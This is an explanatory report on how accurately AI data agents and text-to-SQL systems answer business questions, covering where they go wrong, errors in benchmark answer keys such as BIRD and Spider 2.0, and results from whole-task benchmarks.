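# The accuracy of AI agents that answer business questions from company data

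## How a data agent turns a business question into a number

A data agent is an AI system that answers a plain-language question by finding company data, running queries or code on it and writing up the result. The data usually sit in a data warehouse, a central database where a company gathers records from its other systems, such as orders, payments, customer accounts and website logs, for analysis. Analysts query the warehouse in SQL, the standard database language. In a data agent, a large language model like those behind ChatGPT writes the SQL, so the person asking doesn't need to know SQL or which tables hold the data.

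Text-to-SQL, an older and narrower technique, has a model translate a question directly into one SQL query. *Data Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, grades systems on six levels of autonomy modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. A Level 1 system answers questions and suggests queries but cannot access the databases. At Level 2 it can query databases, run code and call other software, and at Level 3 it assembles whole data pipelines under human supervision. A system that gives an executive a finished figure is therefore at Level 2 or above.

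A data agent also differs from a chatbot that searches company documents. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, contrasts asking what the company's return policy is with asking how many open orders Acme Corp has. A chatbot can find the return policy in a document and quote it. The number of open orders isn't in any document and has to be produced by running a query, so the reader has no passage to look up afterwards.

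VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that thousands of OpenAI's employees use the company's internal data agent every day. Two months later, ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026) put the store it queries at 90,000 datasets. Uber's tool for turning plain English into SQL had about 300 daily users during a limited release, according to *QueryGPT* (Khune, Busch and Johnson, 2024). *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) credits the tool with 1.2 million queries a month, but that figure is the total for Uber's whole data platform.

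Before these tools, most managers got their figures from a dashboard, a page of charts that a named analyst built in advance from queries the analyst wrote and checked. Dashboards can also be wrong. When an OpenAI employee noticed that two of them disagreed about subscriber growth, the agent traced the gap to five separate factors. But a dashboard runs the same query for everyone who opens it, so many people see the same mistake and one of them may eventually report it to the analyst. An agent writes a new query for each question, and the person who asked may be the only one who reviews its work. That person also has less to check the answer against. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes the data agent that staff at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, consult in the company's chat channels. Peng and Zhao write that a colleague who gets one or two numbers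 in a chat message has no trend lines or neighbouring metrics for a "sniff test" and will probably accept a wrong number about an unfamiliar subject.

### Six steps from question to answer

To answer a question such as "What was our revenue last quarter?", an agent has to interpret the words, choose a data source, write a query, run it, read the result and write the answer. Agents often go back and retry steps, but an error at any of the six can still reach the final answer.

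The question is hard to interpret because its words have several possible meanings. "Revenue" can mean everything customers paid or what remained after refunds. "Last quarter" can follow the calendar or the company's fiscal year, and "our" can mean the whole company or the manager's own division. A metric is a business quantity with a definition, such as revenue net of refunds, and the question doesn't specify one exactly. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) classifies a question by the SQL queries that would correctly answer it, given the database and any background documents the system has. The question is ambiguous if two or more of these queries could return different results, and unanswerable if no such query exists. Two readings of "revenue" and two of "last quarter" already give four valid queries, so the manager's question is ambiguous. It would be unanswerable if the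 warehouse held no sales records.

A careful analyst would ask which reading the manager wants. The models that Sullutrone and colleagues tested treated about half of the ambiguous questions as if they had only one meaning. Some companies help the agent by writing down their vocabulary. Uber's *Unlocking Financial Insights with Finch* (2025), about a separate agent for finance staff, describes an index that links "GBs" to gross bookings and "US&C" to the United States and Canada. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent does ask for clarification but falls back on a default if nobody replies. Asked about business growth with no dates, it may assume the last seven or 30 days. That is a reasonable guess, but a manager who meant a different period and overlooks the assumption will misread the number.

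Next the agent needs to choose a table. Ideally the company has designated a source of truth, the table or document that counts as correct for a given metric, but often it has not, or the agent fails to find it. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee on the difficulty of telling similar tables apart: "Some include logged-out users, some don't." Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a warehouse that may have forty plausible datasets for revenue where one governed dataset would do. It attributes the overwhelming majority of its own agent's wrong answers to terms that match several fields, stale data and definitions, and searches that miss the right table although it exists. Anthropic argues that the SQL becomes trivial if the agent correctly maps the question to the data. Emma Tang, who runs data infrastructure at OpenAI, made a similar point to VentureBeat, adding that the model tends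 to settle on a table too confidently and start the analysis too soon.

Ma and colleagues found, by contrast, that agents on their benchmark usually picked the right data but went wrong in planning or carrying out the calculation. The two findings are compatible because they come from different settings. In this benchmark, 16 of the 17 datasets have 27 tables or fewer, and in the main test the agent gets a written description of each database. An agent facing tens of thousands of undescribed or half-described tables has a much harder search. The step that fails most often therefore probably depends on the size and tidiness of the warehouse, and a result from a small, clean warehouse is weak evidence about a large, messy one.

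Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that sells help with such projects, describes a wrong source mapping in a health insurer's data. A user asked for the 30-day hospital readmission rate among Medicare Advantage members with congestive heart failure. Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, enrol in either an Advantage plan or Original Medicare, never both. Two internal systems labelled the plans differently, and the agent matched them on the one word the labels shared, "Medicare". It returned a single rate, to one decimal place, for both populations combined. The user accepted it, and a clinical reviewer caught the error days later. Thoughtworks lists routine controls for the other steps, such as query review and row-count checks, but finds that most companies have none for source mapping.

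Writing the query brings in arithmetic. Imagine a company with two orders last quarter. Order A is worth $100 and has three line items, order B is worth $200 and has one, and the company refunded $50. The warehouse keeps orders, line items and refunds in separate tables. Here are three queries an agent might write:

| What the query does | SQL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joins orders to line items, then sums | `SELECT SUM(o.amount) FROM orders o JOIN line_items l ON l.order_id = o.order_id` | $500 |
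| Sums the orders (gross revenue) | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders` | $300 |
| Sums the orders and subtracts refunds (net revenue) | `SELECT (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders) - (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM refunds)` | $250 |

A join matches rows from two tables. Order A matches three line items, so the joined table has three rows for it, each with the full $100, plus one $200 row for order B. The sum is 3 × $100 + $200 = $500, which is wrong under any definition of revenue. An agent might join the tables because the line items hold the product names and the manager had just asked about products. The correct total is $300, which is the wrong answer only if the manager meant net revenue.

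Refunds can cause another error. Suppose the $50 refund was for order A, and the agent matches each order to its refund, subtracts the refund, and adds up the results. Order B has no refund, so its refund cell is empty, or null in SQL. Subtracting null from $200 gives null, and a SQL sum skips nulls, so the query returns $50, the net value of order A alone. Xu and colleagues list duplicating joins and unhandled nulls among the common faults that "silently invalidate results".

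A flawed query can even return the right number. If order A had contained only one line item, the faulty join would have returned the true gross figure of $300, and its totals would have stayed correct until an order had more than one line item. For this reason, Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, argue that a reviewer should inspect the trace, the full record of an agent's run, including its queries, results, retries and final answer. Longer questions leave more room for error. In their example, an analyst asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer over the past quarter, excluding trial accounts. The agent could total the revenue instead of averaging it, include trial accounts, group by sales office, or use the calendar quarter, and still return the name of a region.

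Companies can use a semantic layer, a maintained set of metric definitions and permitted table joins, so that software, not the model, builds the query. The model picks "net revenue" from a list and the software does the subtraction. This rules out the $500 answer if the definitions are correct, but the agent can still pick "gross revenue" and report $300.

All three queries in the table run without an error. The database engine checks that the SQL is well formed, that the tables and columns exist and that the data types fit, but it cannot check whether the query matches what the manager meant. Khune and colleagues found QueryGPT inventing tables and columns, which makes the query fail with an error. They also found it filtering for trips with the status "Finished" when the database uses "Completed", and that query runs but returns no rows.

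Reading the result therefore takes judgement. The simplest case is an empty result. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent, AgentPoirot, that was asked to measure the effect of a summer marketing campaign on sales. One table stored dates as text and the other as a date type, so the join matched nothing, and the agent concluded that the campaign had no impact. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's agent treats zero rows as a sign of a bad join or filter and tries again. Incomplete results are harder to spot because the query still returns a plausible total. When an OpenAI employee asked why use of one ChatGPT feature had dipped in December 2025, the cause was a logging fault that had undercounted it since mid-November. Similarly, if data for the last three days of a quarter has not yet reached the warehouse, the revenue figure will be a few percent low, which is too small an error to look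 odd.

Finally, the agent writes its answer, which may not match the query it ran. Dutta and Moharir describe a reply that names region B when the query returned region A, and an explanation that says trial accounts are excluded when the query includes them. Leaving out a word can also make an answer false. For example, "Revenue last quarter was $300" is false if $300 was gross revenue.

Sometimes an agent gets the headline number nearly right but does a poor analysis. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an internal agent at Thumbtack, the online marketplace where they work. When asked to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before, the agent came within about 0.3% of the expert's figures, but it used a table other than the designated one and skipped the split into number of projects and revenue per project that the expert considered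 essential. The answer was close enough for a manager who wanted only the total, but it would not have helped one who wanted to know why revenue had changed.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

People tend to call all of these failures "hallucination", but there are at least four kinds, and a check that catches one kind can miss the others.

An invented figure is one that no query result supports. For example, the query returns $300 but the agent reports $312, or the agent gives a figure without running a query. Software can catch most invented figures by comparing the reply with the trace.

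A real figure for the wrong quantity passes that comparison. The $300 offered as net revenue and the blended readmission rate were both exactly what their queries returned. To catch this error, a reviewer has to compare the query with the right definition. Outdated instructions also cause it. Peng and Zhao point out that an agent reading last Tuesday's copy of its guidance will confidently give last Tuesday's wrong answer, even if the data arrived this morning.

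A correctly calculated figure can also be wrong because the data is outdated or incomplete. Suppose the agent computes $250 on Monday and the finance team enters another $20 refund on Tuesday. The definition and the SQL are correct, so reading the query would not reveal the problem. Checking the date of the last update or comparing the row count with the expected number would help.

An agent can also give an unsupported explanation for a correct figure. In an illustration by Peng and Zhao, an agent reports that sign-ups fell 12% on a Tuesday and points to a payment fault that morning, adding that the drop was concentrated in the affected region. The regional detail is evidence for the explanation. Without it, the explanation would rest only on the two events happening on the same day, but it would read just as smoothly. Every check on the number would still pass, because the number is right.

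Any of the four can be a silent error, a wrong answer with no error message or other visible sign of failure. *Fail Loudly* (2026) counted 405 silent errors by one data-science agent across 1,054 tasks.

The count covers three public benchmarks. The same agent failed to deliver an answer on only 84 tasks, so silent errors outnumbered visible failures by nearly five to one.

### Accepting an answer, or declining to give one

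A silent error does harm only when somebody acts on it. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that one should have rejected or checked. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. A manager may doubt the agent and still paste its figure into a slide because the meeting starts in five minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the idea to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on automation, which distinguished misuse (relying on a machine too much) from disuse (ignoring a machine that works). Disuse is also harmful, because a company whose managers ignore a good agent has paid for it and still waits days for its figures.

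Language models make misuse easier because they produce fabricated content in the same fluent, confident prose as facts, so readers can mistake polish for accuracy. Many people who use data agents also cannot read SQL, so showing them the query is honest but gives them little they can check.

The agent can also abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person when the evidence is too weak. Ahmed treats abstention as a normal outcome that designers should plan for. The agent may stop because a customer name matches several records, the user lacks permission, or no table holds the metric. Ahmed compared two agents on 21 questions about synthetic data. One translated each question into a query and ran it, and the other could also refuse or stop when something was missing. The first gave eight confidently wrong answers and the second gave none. They were equally accurate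 on the questions both answered, so the whole gain came from abstaining. Ahmed designed both agents and the test, and 21 questions is a very small sample.

An agent that declines every question is never wrong, so Kolli and colleagues mark an agent down both for answering on weak evidence and for declining when the evidence was sufficient.

### Reports with many figures

Executives rarely ask for a single number. A monthly report may have ten, and accuracy that sounds high for one figure shrinks quickly across ten of them. Suppose each figure is right 95% of the time, which is roughly the accuracy Anthropic reports for its own internal agent. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one figure makes a mistake in any other neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten are right is

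0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each figure in a ten-figure report had a 95% chance of being right, and errors were independent, about four reports in ten would contain at least one wrong figure. With twenty figures, the chance that a report has no errors falls to about 36%. For all ten figures to be right in 95% of reports, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Real reports probably violate the independence assumption. Revenue, profit margin and revenue per customer may all draw on the same table, so one wrong choice of table makes all three wrong. If the ten figures are always right or wrong together, 95% of reports have no errors and the other 5% are wrong throughout. If no report ever has more than one error, only half have no errors. The true share of reports without errors lies between 50% and 95%, and the average number of wrong figures per report is 0.5 in every case.

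When the figures in a report tend to be wrong together, more reports contain no errors, but the wrong reports are harder to catch. A finance director who sees that revenue, margin and revenue per customer agree may think they are correct, when the agreement shows only that they came from the same source.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers most often study data agents with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Experts often produce the key by writing golden queries, whose results serve as the correct answers. A benchmark measures how often an agent gets those particular questions right, provided the key is right. Benchmarks are less suited to open questions. Ma and colleagues, four of whom work for the data-tool company Hasura PromptQL, left out questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single correct answer. Their scoring also accepts a reply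 that contains the right answer next to a wrong statement, so adding an unsupported explanation does not lower an agent's score.

Controlled experiments change one thing, such as whether the agent has a set of metric definitions, and hold the rest fixed. They can show whether that change caused an improvement, at least on the questions tested. Recorded runs inside a company, like those at Thumbtack, can show which of the six steps an agent got wrong and whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. But each company's runs come from one data warehouse with its own conventions, and usually from the people who built the agent.

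None of this shows whether a reader would notice the mistake. To find that out, researchers have to show people wrong answers and watch what they do. Surveys reach many more people, but they record what executives believe or are willing to admit about errors, and nobody can report an error they never discovered. Published incidents show that a failure happened and sometimes what it cost, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many answers agents gave in the same period.

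Much of the detail about data agents comes from companies' accounts of their own. These accounts are often the only source on how a working system operates, and Anthropic and Uber both admit to failures they have not fixed. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models their agents run on, consultancies sell services to fix agents, and each company chooses which figures to publish.

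## Tests of single database queries and the errors in their answer keys

Most published accuracy figures for data agents come from text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a model gets a question and a database and writes a query. Software runs that query and the benchmark's reference ("golden") query and compares the results. The model's execution accuracy is the percentage of its queries whose results match.

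*MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an item from BIRD, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks: "What is the owner's display name of the most popular post?" The query marked correct sorts the posts in an online forum's database by views and returns the username "sharpie". A query that sorted them by upvotes would score zero unless it also returned "sharpie". The score measures agreement with one person's reading of the question. It also gives credit to faulty queries that happen to return the right result.

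### The rise in scores

BIRD has 12,751 questions over 95 databases, and most entrants get a written hint with each question, for example that a loan requires an account of type "OWNER". An early copy of BIRD's leaderboard, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists GPT-4 at 54.9% in July 2023 and the best system at 71.8% a year later. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top entry was at 82.4% on 24 September 2026, compared with 93.0% for a group of data engineers and database students.

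Scores on the other main benchmark, Spider 2.0, rose much faster. The original Spider, from 2018, had become too easy, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.6% on it. In late 2024 the same research group released the harder successor, with databases that often have over 1,000 columns and golden queries that can exceed 100 lines. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* reports that GPT-4o solved only 10.1% of the new tasks. Companies compete most on Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions over data stored with Snowflake, a data warehouse company that pays for the hosting and enters its own systems. The best score on this version rose from 23.8% at release to 96.7% when Tomitsuka and colleagues checked in September 2026.

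### The audit of the answer keys

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the golden queries were correct. They examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset that BIRD's team had presented as high quality, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose golden queries were public.

An AI agent running on OpenAI's o3 model first ran small test queries against the database to check the assumptions in each item's golden query, then wrote a report on the item. Two of the four researchers independently checked every flagged item, and all four discussed any disagreement. They rejected 46 of the agent's 274 flags on BIRD and 9 of its 79 on Spider 2.0-Snow. They then searched the same databases for repeats of the confirmed errors, and added 161 BIRD errors that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had listed earlier,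 most of which the agent had also found.

In the final count, 263 of the 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%) were faulty. The errors fall into four patterns, and an item can have more than one.

| Error pattern | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev items | Spider 2.0-Snow items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | For weather near a given point, the query passes latitude and longitude in the wrong order | 77 | 37 |
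| The query misreads the data | The query joins tables without removing duplicates, which inflates the count | 152 | 44 |
| The background knowledge is wrong | The annotator equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question has several valid readings | The question asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", and two tables have a diagnosis column | 78 | 18 |

Misreading the data was the most common error in both benchmarks. The example in that row is the same mistake that turned $300 of revenue into $500, but here the people writing the answer key made it.

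The audit could have missed errors, since the researchers did not recheck every item the agent passed. But they also defined error broadly, and other counts for BIRD are lower. Wang and colleagues corrected by hand 412 of the 1,534 items, or about 27%, in BIRD's development set, the part that developers can see. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) found 68 errors in 200 randomly chosen items, or 34%. Even the lowest of these three rates is many times the gaps between the leading systems, which Zhou and colleagues put at one to three percentage points.

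### What the errors do to scores and rankings

To measure how answer-key errors affect results, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. CHESS, a system from 2024, rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to joint first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The largest rise and the largest fall were both nine places, and the average move was five.

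The systems ranked in a similar order on the uncorrected sample and the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order), so the sample represented the leaderboard fairly well. The correlation between the rankings on the uncorrected and corrected samples was only 0.32. A company that chose its system from the original ranking could easily have picked a worse one.

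The correction raised the scores of 12 of the 16 systems. On average, it turned 16 answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. Part of the gain probably came from clearer questions and hints rather than the corrected answer key, because the researchers also reworded 19 ambiguous questions and fixed 17 hints.

If the 62.8% error rate applied to the answer key behind the 96.7% top score on Spider 2.0-Snow, about 63 of every 100 answers in the key would be wrong. A system that got every question right would then match the key on about 37. A system that matched it on 97 would have to reproduce at least 60 of the wrong answers, so its true accuracy could be no higher than 40%.

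The real position is probably better than that. Eighteen of the 76 faulty items had ambiguous questions, for which the key's answer may be one of several defensible ones, and a flawed golden query sometimes returns the right result anyway. The key has also changed since Jin and colleagues audited the version of 20 August 2025. They note that the benchmark's team updated the golden queries on 29 October. XLANG Lab lists a fix to its evaluation under 29 October 2024, but the entry sits above one from May 2025 in a newest-first list, so the year is almost certainly a mistake. The 96.7% was the top score almost eleven months after the update, so the two percentages describe different versions of the key.

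That leaves the error rate of the new key unknown. Systems can also score well on wrong answers, because in December 2024 the lab published the expected answers to every question so that developers could test themselves. A developer who adjusts a system until it agrees with those answers will also build in the key's mistakes and unstated conventions. In seven of the audited items, for example, an answer counted as right only if the quotation marks had been stripped from the text, although the question didn't include that instruction. The 96.7% is best read as agreement with a published answer key, and it could be well above the share of questions the system would get right for a user.

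BIRD's answer key has also been corrected, but less successfully. Its team cleaned the development set in 2023 and ran a second review, led by five PhD students and industry engineers, in November 2025. Zhou and colleagues checked the 68 errors they had found against the new release and saw that 47 were unchanged, so at least 23.5% of their random sample is still wrong. They calculate that two systems within about five points of each other on this set can't be reliably ranked, and that the top system can't be distinguished from the next 20. Errors in the key also make the comparison with people unreliable, because the 93.0% human score measures agreement with a key too. BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set that outsiders can't audit, though Zhou and colleagues see signs that it has similar errors.

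### Why a high score does not carry over to a company's warehouse

Even with a perfect answer key, Spider 2.0-Snow would be easier to query than most companies' data. Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that its 547 questions are spread over 152 databases, more than a third of which serve a single question. Two thirds of the questions use public datasets hosted by Google, and another quarter use sample databases, so tutorials and textbooks already describe many of the tables. A model may well have read those descriptions in training, which would not be possible for a company's private tables. In a company, one sale may also affect ten or more tables that have to agree with one another. Tomitsuka and colleagues work for TextQL, which sells data agents, and they make these criticisms while introducing a rival benchmark of whole tasks, but anyone can check the counts.

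*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is the closest attempt at a test on private data. Its current version includes models from late 2025. Its 812 tables come from three organisations: an academic institution, a research laboratory that runs a computer cluster, and a residential facility. None of the data comes from a company's sales or finance department. A BEAVER database has 101.5 tables on average, compared with 6.8 in BIRD.

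One question is about rooms in the "Stata building". The rooms table identifies buildings only by numeric keys, so the model has to look in a separate buildings table to learn that Stata is building 32. It then has to match rooms to courses through the columns FCLT_ROOM_KEY and MEET_PLACE, which have unrelated names and no declared link in the database.

The best result was 11.4%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 running inside ReFoRCE, an agent that explores the columns, writes several candidate queries and takes a majority vote. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 10.8% with the same agent, and *NIFT-SQL* (2026), from November, still reports that figure for the current release. Chen and colleagues compare the 11.4% with ReFoRCE's 62.9% on Spider 2.0, but the two results aren't fully comparable because the 62.9% came from a different model, o3, according to the Spider leaderboard. With o1-preview, the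 same agent got 31.3% on Spider 2.0.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models the right tables, the right joins, the meaning of local terms and a breakdown of each question into parts. GPT-5.2 then reached 30.1%. In a sample of 275 answers that were still wrong, the most common errors (46.8%) were in the structure of the calculation, such as grouping by the wrong thing. Anthropic's argument that SQL becomes trivial once the agent finds the right data doesn't hold for queries this long.

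But BEAVER's questions are not typical of what executives ask. Its average golden query is more than twice as long as Spider 2.0's, and many of its questions ask for things like the variance of course units by department. Among queries that needed local knowledge, ReFoRCE averaged 32.0% across seven models on the simpler ones and 5.4% on the complex ones. A manager's question about last quarter's revenue is more like the simpler queries. BEAVER is easier than real life in one respect, because its annotators had to word each question so that it had only one meaning.

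BEAVER's quality is uneven. Only 254 of its 9,128 questions come from real query logs. GPT-5.2 generated the rest by recombining patterns from those logs, and experts checked them. ReFoRCE scored about as low on the real questions (8.2%) as on the generated ones (9.5%), which suggests that the generated ones are realistic. The reviewers agreed with one another about 83% of the time, so some disputed items probably remain. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that another team checked an early release and found repeated values in columns meant to identify each row uniquely, as well as questions whose answer-key query was null. Repeated identifiers can inflate a sum, just as a bad join can. The BEAVER website now offers 7,978 of the questions for download, and the rest form a private test set, which should limit how much developers can tune their systems to the answer key.

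### Where the "6%" figure comes from

Companies that sell data tools often quote far lower numbers. In an article for business leaders, GSPANN, a consultancy that offers to organise clients' metric definitions, says "the best AI agents" may get only 6% of answers right on "real enterprise data", compared with 86.6% on "clean public datasets". It adds that the best specialised agents solve 17% to 21% of real questions. The article mentions product launches of June 2026, so a reader would take the 6% figure as current. Its references for these numbers are blog posts by Kaelio and Promethium, which also sell data tools.

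The 86.6% is GPT-4o's score on the original Spider. XLANG Lab's page lists 10.1% for the same model on Spider 2.0, and 6.0% appears nowhere on the page. The 6.0% most likely comes from a 2024 result of 5.68% on another version of the test, Spider 2.0-Lite, where GPT-4o ran inside DAIL-SQL, a method designed for the older and easier benchmarks. The 17% and 21% match two 2024 results for OpenAI's o1-preview (17.1% and 21.3%). "The best AI agents" are therefore GPT-4o and o1-preview, both about two years old, and the "real enterprise data" is mostly public datasets.

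*Conversational Analytics*, a March 2026 report from the investment firm Activant Capital, groups Spider 2.0 with the original Spider as "isolated academic benchmarks" on which models score about 86% to 94%. Scores on the Spider 2.0 leaderboard had risen so much by then that one sales argument could present the test as an easy academic exercise while another used it to represent the messy reality of business.

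GSPANN compares its 6% with the 84.5% that Databricks reports for its own product, and credits the whole difference to agreed metric definitions. The two numbers come from different questions, models and years, so the gap can't show how much the definitions contributed. BEAVER's 10.8% for GPT-5.2 is a low figure with better support, but it describes long analytical queries at institutions that are not businesses.

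High figures can mislead in the same way. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026), about a system used inside Amazon, reports that 95.7% of the system's queries on 209 BEAVER questions ran without an error, against 60.8% for a simpler method. An AI judge also compared the two methods' queries, preferring the new system's on 45.5% of the questions and the simpler method's on 34.0%. This comparison ranks the methods but doesn't measure the accuracy of either.

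## Tests of whole analysis tasks

A text-to-SQL test ends when the query returns a result, but answering a business question often takes more work. The agent may need to combine records from two systems that label the same customer differently, clean up dates that people typed by hand, and do a calculation that SQL handles badly. Two benchmarks from 2026 test the whole task. In both, the agent can explore the databases, run Python code and correct itself before submitting an answer, which software then scores.

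### The Data Agent Benchmark

Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark after asking six companies what makes their users' questions hard. The companies worked in technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, business software and healthcare, and all were building their own data agents. Each supplied typical questions, the layout of its data and the steps an analyst would take to answer the questions by hand.

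One of them, a maker of project-management software, kept customers in one database, support tickets in another, sales deals in Salesforce and invoices in a fourth system of a different type. To match customers across these systems, an analyst had to recognise that "IBM" and "International Business Machines" were the same company. To list the deals "at risk", the analyst also had to know the company's own definition, which covered deals due to close within 30 days with less than a 50% chance of closing, and accounts with billing problems or falling usage.

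The companies' data was private, so the researchers deliberately made public datasets messier, spending about 50 hours on each. In a set of federal contracts, they wrote the dollar amounts in a different style on each row, so $1.5 million might appear as "1.5M", as "one million five hundred thousand dollars" or as a sum of two smaller amounts. They also added the kind of errors a bad scanner makes to the contract numbers, swapping 0 for O or 1 for I. They did this separately in each table so that a contract's number no longer matched between the two. In a set of book reviews, they deleted the publisher and publication date and had a language model work them into a sentence of free text. Finally, they split each dataset across at least two database systems.

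The current version has 104 questions over 17 datasets and four database systems. About 73% of the questions require the agent to match identifiers that differ, 84% require it to extract facts from text, and 62% require specialist knowledge, such as the rule that stock volatility should use prices adjusted for splits and dividends. The researchers avoided most of these difficulties when they prepared the answer key, because they worked from the original data, before they degraded it. Two authors also solved every question independently and settled any differences. This process was more careful than the one used for BIRD's answer key, although Ma and colleagues accept that some questions may still be ambiguous.

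Three agents each attempted every question five times, with no internet access. Each agent was a model inside a program that gives it tools and lets it work in steps: GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simpler program with four tools. The scores below are the average share of individual attempts that were correct.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
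|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 datasets | 57% | 52% | 48% |
| Stock indices (3 questions) | 100% | 93% | 80% |
| Sales and customer-service records (13) | 68% | 75% | 69% |
| Federal contracts (10) | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Software vulnerabilities (10) | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Patents (3) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost of all runs | $484 | $294 | $705 |

The questions about sales and customer-service records are the closest to what a manager would ask, and the agents answered roughly seven in ten of them correctly. But several of these questions define the metric. The one about the top seller, for example, defines sales as quantity times unit price and specifies which contracts count.

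The overall score gives each dataset equal weight, so three questions about patents count as much as 13 about sales and service. Weighting every question equally puts GPT-5.5 at about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48%, which swaps second and third place. The benchmark provides stronger evidence that all three agents fail often than that any one of them is the best choice.

Developers made 29 submissions to the public leaderboard in its first five months, but older entries may not be comparable with the 57%. In March 2026, the instructions from UC Berkeley and Hasura PromptQL asked developers to run their own agents on 54 questions over 12 datasets and send in the answers. The benchmark now has 104 questions, and the added ones seem to be harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 52% on all 104, compared with 60% on a set of 54 questions from 12 datasets that is cheaper to run.

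### Right once or right every time

GPT-5.5's score rises to 70% on a measure called pass@5, the chance that at least one of five tries is right. In general, if an agent answers a question n times and gets c answers right, and someone draws k of those answers at random, the chance that at least one of them is right is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent gets two of five tries right and we draw two. There are ten possible pairs, and three of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

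The chance that both answers in the pair are right is C(c, k) / C(n, k) = 1/10. The same five answers therefore give 0.7 for "right at least once", 0.4 for a single try and 0.1 for "right both times".

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code, where a programmer can run several attempts against a set of tests and keep the one that works. A manager who asks a question twice and gets $300 and $250 has no test to show whether either answer is right. If two managers ask the agent the same question before a meeting, they need both answers to be right, so the 0.1 is closer to measuring what a business user needs.

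GPT-5.5 was wrong all five times on 30% of the questions (with datasets weighted equally). On the other 70%, it was right about 81% of the time, since its average accuracy across all questions was 57% and 0.57 / 0.70 ≈ 0.81. It was therefore right on all five tries for at most 54% of the questions.

### Mistakes in planning and calculation

To learn why the agents failed, two authors read 30 failed runs and defined a short list of error types. They then had another model, GPT-5, read one failed run for each combination of question and agent, 196 in all, and mark which of these error types each run contained.

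GPT-5 attributed 57% of the failures to faulty implementation, meaning that the agent had a sound plan and the right data but carried out the calculation badly. It attributed 31% to a faulty plan and 11% to a poor choice of data. In the remaining 1%, the agent made no real attempt.

A typical planning error came from a question about which decade's books had the highest average rating. The agent averaged each book's ratings and then averaged those averages. If one book has 100 reviews averaging 4.0 and another has a single review of 5.0, this method gives 4.5, but the average of all 101 ratings is 4.01. Another agent loaded only 200 reviews and 500 books, although nobody had asked for a sample.

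Many implementation errors came from reading text. Agents almost always searched it with a regular expression, a pattern of characters to match, instead of having a language model read the sentences. One pattern meant to find a publication year matched part of a book's ISBN. Another, meant to find "MALE" in patient records, also matched "FEMALE". In the patents questions, which no agent ever solved in the main test, dates appeared in forms the patterns didn't cover, such as "March the 18th, 2019". All of these programs run without raising an error and return a plausible answer.

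The split between planning and implementation failures is uncertain. When one author labelled 30 failed runs by hand, the labels matched GPT-5's exactly in 20, partly in three and not at all in seven. A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, attributed 44% of failures to implementation and 42% to planning. Both judges found that choosing the wrong data was much rarer, at 11% and 13%. The distinction matters because a manager could spot a bad plan in a plain summary of the steps, but only someone who reads the code would find the "FEMALE" mistake.

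hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, an account of a talk by Shreya Shankar, one of the benchmark's lead authors, adds that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it. This fits Emma Tang's complaint that OpenAI's agent starts its analysis too soon.

Ma and colleagues also tested how much the agents benefited from background information. In the main test, the agents got a description of each database and hints about how the researchers had damaged the data. The researchers then removed the hints, and after that the descriptions too.

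| What the agent received | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and hints | 57% | 52% | 48% |
| Descriptions only | 58% | 48% | 50% |
| Neither | 55% | 47% | 43% |

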